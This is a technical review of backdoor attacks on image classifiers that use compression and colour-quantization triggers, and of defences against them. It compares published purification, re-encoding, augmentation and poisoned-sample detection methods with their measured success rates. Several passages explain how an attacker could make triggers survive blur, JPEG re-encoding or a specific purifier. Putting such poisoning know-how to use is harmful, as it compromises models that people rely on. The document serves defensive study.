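SemPurify computes the embedding from the original picture, before the blur, so the embedding may carry some of the trigger past the blur. Tests on Imagenette provide weak evidence of this. For a trigger made of a faint cartoon laid over the whole picture, the ASR was 0.31% with guidance by words alone and 6.96% with guidance by the embedding alone. The words could not replace the embedding, though, because clean accuracy was only 56.78% with words alone, compared with 79.36% when SemPurify used both. It is not yet known whether the embedding would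 also preserve compression traces.

The comparison by Yu and colleagues also shows that a purifier that works on tiny images can fail on larger ones. One of their triggers is faint noise blended over the entire image, so it covers at least as much of the image as a compression trace does. On CIFAR-10, SampDetox cut this trigger's ASR to 0.72% and DataElixir cut it to 0.97%. On 256 by 256 pixel Imagenette images, they left it at 97.71% and 96.66%. SemPurify reduced it to 1.17% on CIFAR-10 and 0.28% on Imagenette.

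These methods also differ a lot in speed and memory use. On a data-center GPU, ShrinkPad took under 0.005 seconds per Imagenette image, SemPurify 0.51, ZIP 1.04, SampDetox 12.2 and DataElixir 15.3. SemPurify needed about 5.8 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than three times as much as any of the others.

### Results on color quantization

Neither Miah and Bi nor Yu and colleagues include a compression trigger in their comparisons. Their results therefore give no measured ASR on such a trigger for ShrinkPad, ZIP, SampDetox, DataElixir, Lite-BD or SemPurify. The closest relative they tested is BppAttack, which rounds colors in much the same way as JPEG rounds wave coefficients. Miah and Bi report these results for it on CIFAR-10:

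| Purifier | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered pictures labeled correctly (%) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.5 | not reported | – |
| ShrinkPad | 58.8 | 72.7 | 34.5 | not reported |
| ZIP | 4.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 2.42 |
| SampDetox | 4.4 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 9.42 |
| Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN | 1.3 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 0.06 |
| Lite-BD with SwinIR | 5.8 | 86.3 | 76.7 | 0.06 |

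Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN performs best on every measure and is about 40 times faster than ZIP. However, it lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, or roughly one extra mistake in every 16 clean pictures. A service would make these extra mistakes even if it almost never received a triggered picture.

Almost all of the protection came from shrinking and enlarging. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, shrinking and enlarging alone cut the ASR of BppAttack to 2.4%, while the frequency stage alone left it at 98.7%. Removing a ring of frequencies also moves the pixels away from the 32 permitted color levels, so the backdoor apparently still works without those exact levels. It may rely instead on the grainy texture that dithering leaves, which spans more than one ring.

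This is mildly encouraging for JPEG triggers, because shrinking an image by a random factor breaks up JPEG's grid of 8 by 8 blocks just as it breaks up a dithering texture. But JPEG also removes fine detail that shrinking cannot restore, so removing the trigger would depend on whether the super-resolution network adds enough convincing detail.

There is less reason to expect success against the compression-adapted attack. If two quarters of a picture are softer than the other two, they will probably still be softer after shrinking. Lite-BD's first stage also did badly against drawn triggers that vary smoothly or repeat across the picture, leaving attack success at 94.4% for a low-frequency trigger and 95.3% for regular stripes. Adding the second stage cut these rates to 11.1% and 22.6%, but that stage removes one band of frequencies, and uneven detail is probably not confined to one band.

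The results for BppAttack were weaker on the other two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothes) and the GTSRB traffic signs. All figures are in percent:

| Purifier | Fashion-MNIST, ASR | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | GTSRB, ASR | GTSRB, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 92.1 |
| ShrinkPad | 100 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| ZIP | 6.0 | 92.6 | 12.5 | 93.7 |
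| SampDetox | 1.7 | 91.2 | 13.8 | 87.3 |
| Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN | 1.7 | 54.7 | 4.4 | 75.1 |
| Lite-BD with SwinIR | 1.1 | 59.2 | 9.3 | 79.6 |

Lite-BD kept the ASR low on both, but it made the classifier nearly useless on clean pictures of clothes. Strangely, the classifier was much more accurate on triggered pictures than on clean ones, labeling 79.5% of them correctly for the Real-ESRGAN version. This is probably because the second stage has many chances to change a clean picture's correct label to a wrong one.

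A low ASR can also mean that the purifier has damaged the image too much for the classifier to recognize it. ShrinkPad had the lowest ASR in its column, 3.6% on traffic signs, but the classifier recognized fewer than one in ten clean signs after purification. ZIP's 12.5% probably overstates the attack's success. The classifier also labeled 93.1% of the triggered signs correctly after ZIP, and the two figures add up to more than 100%, so the ASR seems to count some signs that really belong to the target class.

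On these two datasets, ZIP seems the better choice if the defender has the time to run it. But ZIP had an advantage over Lite-BD. Miah and Bi point out that its diffusion model, like SampDetox's, was trained on the datasets used in the test, while Lite-BD used general-purpose networks. A customer of a remote service may not have suitable images to train a diffusion model.

### Repainting only the suspicious parts

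Another way to limit damage to clean pictures is to alter only the part that contains the trigger. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) does this with a purifier called TRIM. It divides the picture into regions with a segmentation network, repaints one region at a time from its surroundings, and reclassifies the picture each time. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then repaints all the marked regions together in the original picture.

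TRIM skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because repainting the main object would change the label of any picture. It cut the average ASR of drawn triggers on CIFAR-10 from 97.94% to 3.77%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.89% to 85.83%.

TRIM is poorly suited to compression triggers. Compression leaves traces across the entire picture, so most of them would remain after TRIM repainted one small region. The label would probably not change, and TRIM would return the picture unchanged. Removing the size limit is unlikely to help, because TRIM would then repaint the object the classifier is supposed to recognize. Even with drawn triggers, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from about 2% to 8.5% when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy let TRIM consider regions of any size.

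The tests include no compression trigger. TRIM cut the ASR of a blended trigger to 6.13% on CIFAR-10, but the triggers in this comparison measured 3 by 3 pixels, whereas blended triggers often cover the whole picture. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well TRIM would work against artifacts that cover the image.

### Triggers that survive blur and noise

The available evidence on purifying images with compression triggers comes from the researchers who designed the attacks, and they tested simple operations. Li and colleagues found that their compression-adapted attack kept an ASR of 98.72% after mild blurring and 100% after mild noise. This would be expected if the model compares one part of the picture with another. Mild blur softens every square of the checkerboard mask, but the detailed squares remain more detailed than their neighbors, and noise affects all the squares alike.

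Stronger blur would do more damage to the trigger, but also to the picture. The attacker can respond by making the trigger coarser. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, measured this contest between attacker and defender in some detail. Their trigger is a drawn pattern, unrelated to the checkerboard mask of Li and colleagues apart from the shape. It makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker:

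T(x) = clip(x + α(−1)^(u+v))

Here (u,v) is the pixel's position, α is the strength, and clip keeps the result within the valid range. With α at 10 out of 255 brightness levels, 20 correctly labeled poisoned images were enough for an ASR of 95.72% on CIFAR-10.

A pattern that alternates at every pixel is the finest detail a picture can hold, so blur and JPEG should remove it easily. Yang, Huang and colleagues therefore also tried a coarser pattern, which alternates every two pixels, and raised the number of poisoned images to 100. They measured the ASR at the strength used in training and with the test-time pattern twice as strong. All figures are in percent:

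| Cleaning step | Fine pattern, training strength | Coarse pattern, training strength | Coarse pattern, double strength | Clean accuracy with the fine-pattern model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak blur (σ = 0.5) | 95.97 | 43.50 | 90.91 | 94.29 |
| Strong blur (σ = 1.0) | 0.67 | 70.84 | 99.84 | 93.08 |
| Averaging over 5 by 5 pixels | 1.18 | 15.30 | 72.64 | 88.41 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 44.77 | 52.81 | 98.01 | 93.86 |
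| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.80 | 23.87 | 94.64 | 91.49 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.85 | 3.10 | 52.67 | 89.73 |

Strong cleaning almost eliminated the fine pattern. The coarse pattern survived most of the filters, and even did better after strong blur than after weak blur. But when it was used at the same strength as in training, JPEG compression at quality 50 cut its ASR to 3.10%. Many of the high ASRs depend on doubling the pattern's strength, which makes it easier to see. Yang, Huang and colleagues changed the pattern and the number of poisoned images at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

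The attack worked better on images of a more realistic size. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels, the coarse pattern still had an ASR of 20.66% after JPEG compression at quality 50, and 67.86% when the attacker made the pattern one and a half times as strong.

Knowing the exact pattern was not enough to remove the trigger either. Yang, Huang and colleagues built a filter that estimates how much of the fine checkerboard a picture contains and subtracts it. After filtering, the attack success rate was still 50.04% on CIFAR-10, and 89.19% when the attacker doubled the pattern's strength.

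An attacker who uses compression has similar options. In the compression-adapted attack, they can choose a mask with larger squares. In the plain compression attack, they can compress more coarsely, although this might weaken the response if the image quality no longer matches that of the poisoned images.

An attacker who controls training can also prepare for a particular purifier. The training method of Xue and colleagues pairs each triggered picture with a compressed copy, but the second copy does not have to come from a codec. The attacker could instead run the triggered pictures through Lite-BD's first stage, since the super-resolution networks are publicly available, and train the model to respond to the result. The random shrinking factor would make this harder, but the attacker could include copies at many different factors. Miah and Bi tested Lite-BD only on existing attacks, none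 of which included this preparation.

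## Does re-encoding every training image the same way remove the trigger?

A defender who trains the model can re-encode the whole dataset before training (dataset standardization). Like JPEG purification, this adds compression traces to clean images, but here that is intended, because traces that appear with every label do not help the network predict any of them.

Availability attacks and backdoors both rely on shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) gives the example of networks that failed to recognize cows without grass behind them. If the training pictures had also shown horses, dogs and cars on grass, grass would have been a poor predictor of cows. Standardization similarly aims to give images of every class the same compression traces, so that the traces don't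 predict the label.

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the attacker compressed 500 of 50,000 pictures, 50 from each class, and labeled them all "cat". Standardization compresses all 50,000 pictures, and 5,450 of them are labeled "cat" (the 5,000 real cats and 450 relabeled pictures of other things). The share of compressed pictures labeled "cat" therefore falls from 100% before standardization to 10.9% afterwards, barely above the 10% expected without an attack. In a clean-label attack it falls to exactly 10%, because the attacker changes no labels.

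Re-encoding leaves the 450 wrong labels in the data. A network may memorize some of those images, but that does not give it a general rule for compressed images of trucks.

Re-encoding the training images the same way helps only a defender who controls training. Against the original attack in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, someone who buys the finished model could at most fine-tune it on re-encoded images, which is a form of model repair.

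### Attack success when all images share a codec

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who wanted to show a weakness in earlier attacks and did not propose a defense. They created poisoned images with JPEG or WebP, as in the plain compression attack, then passed clean and poisoned images through the same learned codec. They repeated this with the JPEG-conditioned attack. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent, including results when the attacker controlled how the codec distributed detail.

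| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary shared codec | CelebA, ordinary shared codec | CIFAR-10, attacker controls codec | CelebA, attacker controls codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compression | 23.20 | 30.84 | 95.10 | 93.96 |
| JPEG-conditioned | 27.10 | 28.62 | 98.20 | 97.54 |

In tests by Yang and colleagues, the plain compression attack had reached 100% success on both datasets when the clean images were uncompressed CIFAR-10 pictures or ordinary CelebA files. The shared codec therefore removed most of the attack's effect.

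On CelebA, re-encoding may have removed the entire backdoor. The ASRs of 28.62% and 30.84% are close to the 28.08% that Duan and colleagues measured when their backdoor was inactive, though the comparison holds only if the target class was equally common in both sets of tests. On CIFAR-10, the ASR with an inactive backdoor is about 10%, so 23.20% suggests that part of the backdoor survived. In the same study, the ASR of FTrojan, an attack that adds a faint pattern to chosen frequencies, fell to 12.53% on CIFAR-10 with one network.

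The second row is in effect another version of the plain compression attack, because Li and colleagues used a fixed JPEG step instead of joint training. A model that an attacker has trained to respond to JPEG would be unaffected.

The codec ran after the attacker's own compression, as a defender would want, but it probably ran on the test images too, because Li and colleagues define normal performance as accuracy on decompressed images. If so, the ASR could be low because the network did not learn the trigger or because the codec damaged the trigger in the test images. The experiment does not separate these causes, so a defender who re-encodes only the training data can't count on the same result.

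#### When the attacker runs the shared encoder

The two right-hand columns of the table show why the defender should run the encoder. Li and colleagues restored the attacks with a method they call Universal Attack Reactivation, which tells the codec to spend more data on the parts of each poisoned picture where the trigger is likely to lie. It computes the mask M for a poisoned picture x as

M = Norm(Mean|F⁻¹(h(F(x)))|).

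F is the Fourier transform, h keeps only frequencies above a threshold, Mean averages over the three color channels, and Norm scales the result to between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore high where the picture has a lot of fine detail, and the codec preserves that detail along with the trigger.

Uneven encoding could itself become a trigger if only the poisoned pictures had it. To avoid this, Li and colleagues encoded each clean picture with a mask taken from a randomly chosen poisoned one. This small-scale version of standardization only partly worked. They tested it on traffic signs with three older attacks, FTrojan, BppAttack and WaNet (which slightly warps the picture). When they left out the original trigger but kept the masks, the ASR was still between 41% and 48%, compared with below 1% when they left out both.

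One likely explanation is that each poisoned picture had a mask made from its own details, while each clean picture had a mask made from another picture's details. Both groups went through the same type of processing, but a network could still learn whether a picture and its mask matched. Standardization works only if the processing leaves no difference that correlates with the label, and using the same software does not guarantee this.

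A defender can partly undo the attack by recompressing the data afterwards. Reactivated FTrojan had an attack success rate of 89.34% on traffic signs, but JPEG compression cut it to 25.56% at quality 90 and 10.83% at quality 50. Li and colleagues did not repeat this test with the reactivated compression attacks.

#### Color quantization under the same codec

A shared codec also weakened BppAttack, whose trigger is a reduced number of colors. Across four network designs, Li and colleagues measured these ranges with the learned codec Mbt-2018:

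| Dataset | Lowest ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.07 | 44.17 |
| GTSRB | 22.75 | 42.25 |
| CelebA | 31.32 | 32.73 |

The mechanism is different here. The codec changes pixel values and damages the pattern that color quantization left, but it does not reduce the number of colors in every picture. To standardize the artifact itself, a defender would reduce the colors of every training picture in the same way, which this experiment does not test.

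These results also show that wrong labels can lower clean accuracy even after the trigger stops working. BppAttack poisoned 20% of the images, and the ResNet-18 trained on them had a clean accuracy of 90.78% on traffic signs, compared with 99.22% for an unpoisoned model under the same codec. Some of that loss probably comes from thousands of mislabeled signs whose labels the network could no longer predict from the trigger. At the 1% poisoning rates that work for plain compression triggers, the loss should be much smaller.

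### Why the defender has to encode last

Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor by re-saving some of CelebA's JPEG files, so a shared file format is not enough to rule out a trigger. A defender has to collect all the data and then re-encode every file, including those already in the right format.

Even this may leave a trace. Suppose the attacker's encoder uses a step of 16 for one DCT coefficient, and the defender's uses a step of 10. In a clean picture that has never been compressed, a coefficient of 37 goes through one rounding:

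37 → 10 × round(37/10) = 40.

In a poisoned picture, the same coefficient goes through two:

37 → 16 × round(37/16) = 32 → 10 × round(32/10) = 30.

Both results are multiples of 10, but they differ, and the difference is clearer across many coefficients. After the attacker's pass, the possible positive values are 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 and so on. The defender's pass turns these into 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80, so the values 10, 40 and 70, which occur in a clean picture, are missing. Forensic analysts use such gaps to identify re-saved photographs, and a neural network could learn them too. The decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers between the two passes, which blurs the gaps but doesn't necessarily remove them.

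How much of the earlier compression trace survives depends on the settings of both encoders. If both use a step of 8, the first rounds 37 to 40 and the second leaves it at 40. The poisoned picture hardly changes, while the clean one gains the same trace. This is the best case for the defender, and it may be fairly common because the plain compression attack uses the default setting of popular software.

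Re-encoding works less well if the attacker compressed more coarsely than the defender does. Suppose the attacker saves at quality 50 and the defender at quality 75. The value for a block's average brightness is then rounded to a multiple of 16 and later to a multiple of 8, so 37 becomes 32 and the second rounding leaves it at 32. In a picture that only the defender compressed, it would be 40. The poisoned picture's values remain multiples of 16, so re-encoding leaves the trace almost intact. It also doesn't restore the fine detail that the attacker's compression removed.

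This could help the attacker in practice, since Yang and colleagues found that coarse compression needs the fewest poisoned images. They did not test whether the backdoor survives re-encoding the dataset at a higher quality, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect some of the trace to remain.

A coarser second compression hides more of the trace left by the first, but it badly degrades the training set. With a defender's step of 40, which corresponds to quality 20 for average brightness, 32 and 48 both become 40, while 64, 80 and 96 all become 80. No value is missing any more, but some are still more common than they would be after one compression, because three earlier values become 80 and only two become 40.

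Resizing images slightly before re-encoding them might work better than re-encoding them at lower quality, because resizing breaks up the block grid left by the attacker's compression. It would not restore lost detail, though, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measure its effect as a training defense.

### Recompressing the compression-adapted attack

Re-encoding every image the same way works less well against the compression-adapted attack, because its trigger is the position of the missing detail, which forms a checkerboard. Ordinary JPEG compression does not add this checkerboard to clean images. It can only weaken the checkerboard in poisoned images, by removing detail from the squares that had kept it.

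Li and colleagues applied JPEG to traffic-sign pictures that had already gone through the attacker's encoder. They tried two checkerboards, a pattern of concentric squares, and an attack that picks one of the three at random for each poisoned picture. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Mask | No recompression | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 checkerboard | 100 | 79.59 | 95.65 | 97.08 |
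| 8 by 8 checkerboard | 100 | 73.27 | 88.87 | 96.57 |
| Concentric squares | 100 | not reported | 96.37 | 98.13 |
| Random choice of the three | 100 | not reported | 85.32 | 95.27 |

Even at quality 50, the network gave about three quarters of triggered pictures the attacker's label. The coarser checkerboard survived better, as one would expect if the network compares large areas of the picture. Mixing the masks made the attack less robust, perhaps because each mask then appeared in only a third of the poisoned images.

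Recompression also reduced accuracy on clean pictures. At quality 50, accuracy fell by 6.38 to 9.11 percentage points across the attacks tested. With the 8 by 8 checkerboard, it fell from 99.13% to 90.02%, or from about one mistake in 115 signs to one in ten. At quality 90 it was 98.97%, but that setting offered almost no protection.

The measurements are less consistent between these settings. At quality 75, clean accuracy was 96.81% with the coarse checkerboard and 92.84% with the fine one. Both attacks encode clean pictures identically, so the mask should make little difference to accuracy on them. The gap suggests that the loss of clean accuracy varies a good deal between training runs, so no single figure is very reliable.

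Li and colleagues don't specify whether they recompressed the training pictures, the test pictures or both. If they recompressed only the test pictures, the experiment measures purification, and the model may have lost accuracy because it wasn't trained on such pictures. One reason to suspect this is that an unpoisoned ResNet-18 still classified 98.32% of traffic signs correctly when all the pictures were compressed with JPEG, although the quality setting may have been higher. Training on the recompressed pictures might therefore reduce the loss of accuracy, but the network could also learn whatever remains of the checkerboard.

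In another experiment, Li and colleagues blurred every traffic-sign picture in the training set, clean and poisoned alike, before training a ResNet-18. The 2 by 2 checkerboard still had an ASR of 100% after a 3 by 3 pixel blur and 96.21% after a 7 by 7 pixel blur. The 8 by 8 checkerboard had ASRs of 93.87% and 80.73%. The larger blur is substantial for pictures only 64 pixels wide, but Li and colleagues do not report how it affected clean accuracy. This is the clearest sign that treating all training images alike can fail when the treatment does not reproduce the artifact.

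A defender could instead encode each training picture with a random uneven mask. Clean pictures of every class would then have sharper and softer regions, and no particular layout would be likely to predict a label. This might work against an unknown checkerboard if the random masks were varied enough. But it may not be enough, because using a shared type of mask did not remove every difference in the earlier experiment with borrowed masks.

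### Fixed or random compression

Random compression during training, a form of data augmentation, is an alternative to a single fixed pass. Each time the training program loads a picture, it chooses a random quality factor, and perhaps a random codec, so the picture has different compression errors in different rounds of training.

Augmentation can weaken the shortcut without changing every picture. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose the program compresses each clean picture half the time. In an average round, about 24,750 clean pictures have compression traces, along with the 500 poisoned ones. About 2,975 of these 25,250 pictures, or 11.8%, are labeled "cat", slightly more than the 10.9% when every picture is compressed.

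Random re-encoding settings have an advantage against an attacker who knows the defense. If the defender always uses the same encoder, the attacker can test it in advance and look for an initial compression setting that leaves a recognizable trace even after re-encoding. Li and colleagues found that the Narcissus pattern transferred poorly between two learned codecs, which is some indirect evidence that unpredictable codecs could make this preparation harder.

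Even if the defender re-encodes images at random settings, compression history can still distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. A poisoned image has been through the attacker's encoder and then the defender's, while a clean one may have been through only the defender's. The defender could compress every image twice at random settings, so that many clean images also show signs of double compression. This would cover more possible histories but further degrade the images.

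Random compression can help an attacker who uses a drawn trigger. If a defender randomly compresses a dataset that contains undetected poisoned images, this produces the same kind of compressed copies that Xue and colleagues used to help their triggers survive compression. The model may then learn to recognize the drawn trigger after compression, and a JPEG purifier would be less likely to stop it later. Xue and colleagues also changed the training objective, so random compression alone could have a smaller effect.

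#### Evidence from other augmentations

Results on other types of augmentation show why the form of the trigger matters. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested two methods on CIFAR-10. Mixup blends two whole pictures and mixes their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels according to area. The trigger was a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in pictures of the target class. The table gives averages over four runs, in percent:

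| Training | ASR, whole class poisoned | Clean accuracy, whole class poisoned | ASR, 10% of class poisoned | Clean accuracy, 10% of class poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 85 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixup | 100 | 85 | 42 | 95 |
| CutMix | 36 | 94 | 23 | 95 |

CutMix raised accuracy by nine points when the attacker had poisoned the whole class. With ordinary training, the network relied on the patch to recognize that class, so it did badly on pictures without it. CutMix often removed or cut through the patch, so the network also had to learn the objects.

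The same explanation makes CutMix less promising against compression. Compression traces cover the entire picture, so any rectangle cut from a compressed cat picture still contains them. CutMix also gives the combined picture a share of the "cat" label proportional to the rectangle's area, so the traces would still predict the label. Mixup has a similar weakness, although blending two pictures disturbs the exact coefficient values. Borgnia and colleagues did not test an artifact that covers the whole image, so their good CutMix result should not be assumed to hold for one.

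They did test attackers who prepare for the defense, but with a different kind of poisoning, which aims to misclassify one chosen picture without a trigger. Mixup cut the basic attack's success rate from 90% to 45%, but the rate rose to 72% when the attacker designed the poisoned images on networks trained with mixup. The strongest augmentation, which repeatedly trained on the worst of several partly blacked-out versions of a picture, held the adaptive attacker to a 20% success rate but reduced accuracy from 92.08% to 86.05%. Random compression could have the same trade-off, since an attacker can account for it when choosing a trigger.

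### The cost in accuracy

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) measured how compressing a whole training set affects availability poisons, which are faint changes that someone adds to images to make them useless for training. A network that learns these changes as shortcuts does badly on ordinary images. Converting all the training images to grayscale or compressing them with JPEG weakened all 12 poisoning methods in the study.

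That success does not show that JPEG stops compression backdoors. JPEG worked there by removing patterns that somebody had added, whereas standardization against a compression trigger works by making the trace common. The study does show what JPEG can cost when there is no poisoning at all. These are the clean accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Without compression | With JPEG | Loss in percentage points |
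|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.68 | 85.38 | 9.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.44 | 57.79 | 19.65 |
| ImageNet subset | 62.04 | 58.20 | 3.84 |

CIFAR-100 images are as small as those in CIFAR-10 but span a hundred classes, so the network has to make finer distinctions with the detail that remains. ImageNet images are larger, which probably explains the smaller loss. The loss for a defender with full-size photographs may therefore be lower than the CIFAR results suggest.

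Re-encoding can reduce accuracy partly because a network trained only on compressed images may do worse on uncompressed ones, so a defender who standardizes the training set should normally put incoming images through the same encoder. Random compression is more flexible because it exposes the network to a range of qualities. *Shield* (2018) "vaccinated" a model by training it on compressed images, so that it would handle JPEG compression better when JPEG was used as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a normal model. The attack was different, but the defender also had to keep the classifier accurate on compressed images.

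## Can poisoned images be found in the training data?

Re-encoding every training image leaves any wrong labels in place and can reduce accuracy, so a defender who controls training might prefer to find and remove the poisoned images. The defender could look for them using the features a network computes from each image, how quickly the network learns the image, or the image's pixels and file.

### Unusual features

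Before choosing a label, a neural network converts a picture into a list of numbers called features. If an attacker compresses a picture of a truck and labels it "cat", the network can only learn that label from the traces of compression or by memorizing the picture, whereas it can recognize a real cat by its ears and fur. If this difference shows up in the features, a defender can separate the poisoned pictures from the real cats without knowing what the trigger looks like.

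Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a procedure for this. The defender first trains a network on the whole dataset, including any poisoned images. For each label, the defender takes the features R(xᵢ) of every image with that label from a layer near the end of the network and subtracts their average R̄. The defender then finds the direction v along which these centered features vary most (the top singular vector) and gives each image an outlier score:

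score(xᵢ) = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

Finally, the defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

This works if the poisoned images are far enough from the clean ones. Suppose they make up a share ε of a class, and the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction. Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side if

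‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ_clean and μ_poisoned are the groups' average features. The fewer poisoned images there are, the further away they have to be. If an attacker moves 2,500 compressed images into CIFAR-10's cat class, which has 5,000, ε is one third and the averages must be about 4.2σ apart. With 50 images, ε is about 1% and the distance rises to nearly 25σ. The method may still work at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

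In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues used small marks as triggers, such as a single colored pixel or an X. They marked 250 or 500 images from one class and added them to another. With 500, the ASR ranged from 89.8% to 99.9%. After they removed suspected images, at most 7 of the 500 were left, and the retrained network's ASR was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

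Most of the removed images are clean. The defender has to assume a maximum number of poisoned images, and the procedure deletes one and a half times that number from every class. With a maximum of 250, it deletes 3,750 images across CIFAR-10's ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, so removing the clean images did little harm.

The same rule would delete most of the clean images in a larger attack. At the 5% poisoning rate that Yang and colleagues used for the plain compression attack, CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 poisoned images. The rule would delete 3,750 images from every class and leave fewer than 1,000 in each clean one. To avoid this, the defender would first need to work out which class was poisoned.

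#### Looking for two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups of images instead of outliers. They take the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for all images with one label and reduce them to ten numbers per image. They then run k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, here two.

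K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A quick check is to compare their sizes, because an attack usually produces one small cluster. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The check that worked best was to train a new network without one of the clusters and have it classify the images left out. The network mostly gives clean images the label they already had, and poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

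On handwritten digits with a small corner pattern and a 10% poisoning rate, this clustering put 99.97% of images in the right group, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. On traffic signs with a picture of a sticky note as the trigger, it grouped every image correctly. It also worked when the poisoned images came from several classes, as they usually would in a compression attack.

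However, cluster size would be a poor way to detect a large compression attack. Clean classes in these tests sometimes split 70 to 30, and a class of 7,500 images that included 2,500 compressed ones would split 67 to 33 even with perfect clustering. If only 50 images were compressed, k-means might not separate them at all, because dividing the 5,000 real cats into two groups could fit the data better.

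#### Faint triggers

Neither Tran and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested their method on a compression trigger, and Yang and colleagues tried other defenses but not these two. Both methods may still work against dirty-label attacks. In those attacks, the compression trace is the only general rule that explains the wrong labels, so a network that has learned the backdoor must carry some sign of the trace into its later layers.

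That sign may still be too weak for the poisoned images to form a separate group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* warns that features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. However, Tran and colleagues removed nearly all the poisoned images in similar attacks, so the outcome seems to depend on the method and training details as well as the trigger's subtlety.

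In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained triggered ones. Many clean sets even had more suspicious silhouette scores than the mixed ones. But these backdoors arose in ordinary training, without poisoned images to teach the network to link the trigger to a label, so the result is weak evidence about a planted compression trigger.

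The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues still describes feature-based filters as effective against many dirty-label and patch attacks. Researchers have also continued to develop spectral signatures, but *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, and code has no equivalent of a compression trace.

### Images that a network learns too quickly

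Networks tend to learn easy rules before hard ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured this on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training images. In every case the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few training passes does not work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. If the defender waits longer, many clean images will also have a low loss.

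Li, Koren and colleagues therefore widen the gap before they separate the images. Early in training, they replace the loss ℓ for each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where γ is 0.5. When an image's loss falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. Clean images tend to stay near or above this level, while many poisoned images drop well below it because the network learns them so fast. The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

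Later in training, the network learns the remaining images as usual but unlearns the isolated ones:

L = (average ℓ over remaining images) − (average ℓ over isolated images).

Minimizing L raises the loss on the isolated images, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class even if most poisoned images stay in the dataset. Li, Koren and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the training images was enough even when half of them were poisoned. Across ten attacks, the ASR fell to around the level of random guessing, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

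None of the ten attacks used compression. A coarse JPEG trace in 5% of the images should be easy to learn, and in the same experiments the loss fell faster with stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates. An attacker could slow that fall by compressing more lightly or poisoning fewer images, but either change would also make the backdoor harder to plant.

Isolating a fixed share of the training data also causes problems when few images are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the isolated 1% is 500 images. If the attacker compressed only 50, at least 450 of the isolated images are clean, and the defender trains the network to get them wrong. Isolating fewer images would reduce the damage, but the defender doesn't know how many are poisoned.

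### Traces in the pixels

A defender who suspects compression can look for its traces directly. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a general detector of this kind, although it was designed for drawn triggers. In natural pictures, fine wave patterns are much weaker than coarse ones because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. Pasting a patch or blending in a second picture adds fine detail.

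Their detector is a neural network that takes the DCT of a whole image as input. They trained it on clean images and on copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint second image. None of the attacks' triggers appeared in training, but the detector found 98.5% of triggered images on average.

False alarms were more of a problem. Half the test images were clean, so the reported accuracy and detection rate imply a false-alarm rate, for a watermark trigger, of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. When Zeng and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 detector on traffic signs without adjusting it, the detector found nearly every triggered sign but also flagged about 63% of the clean ones.

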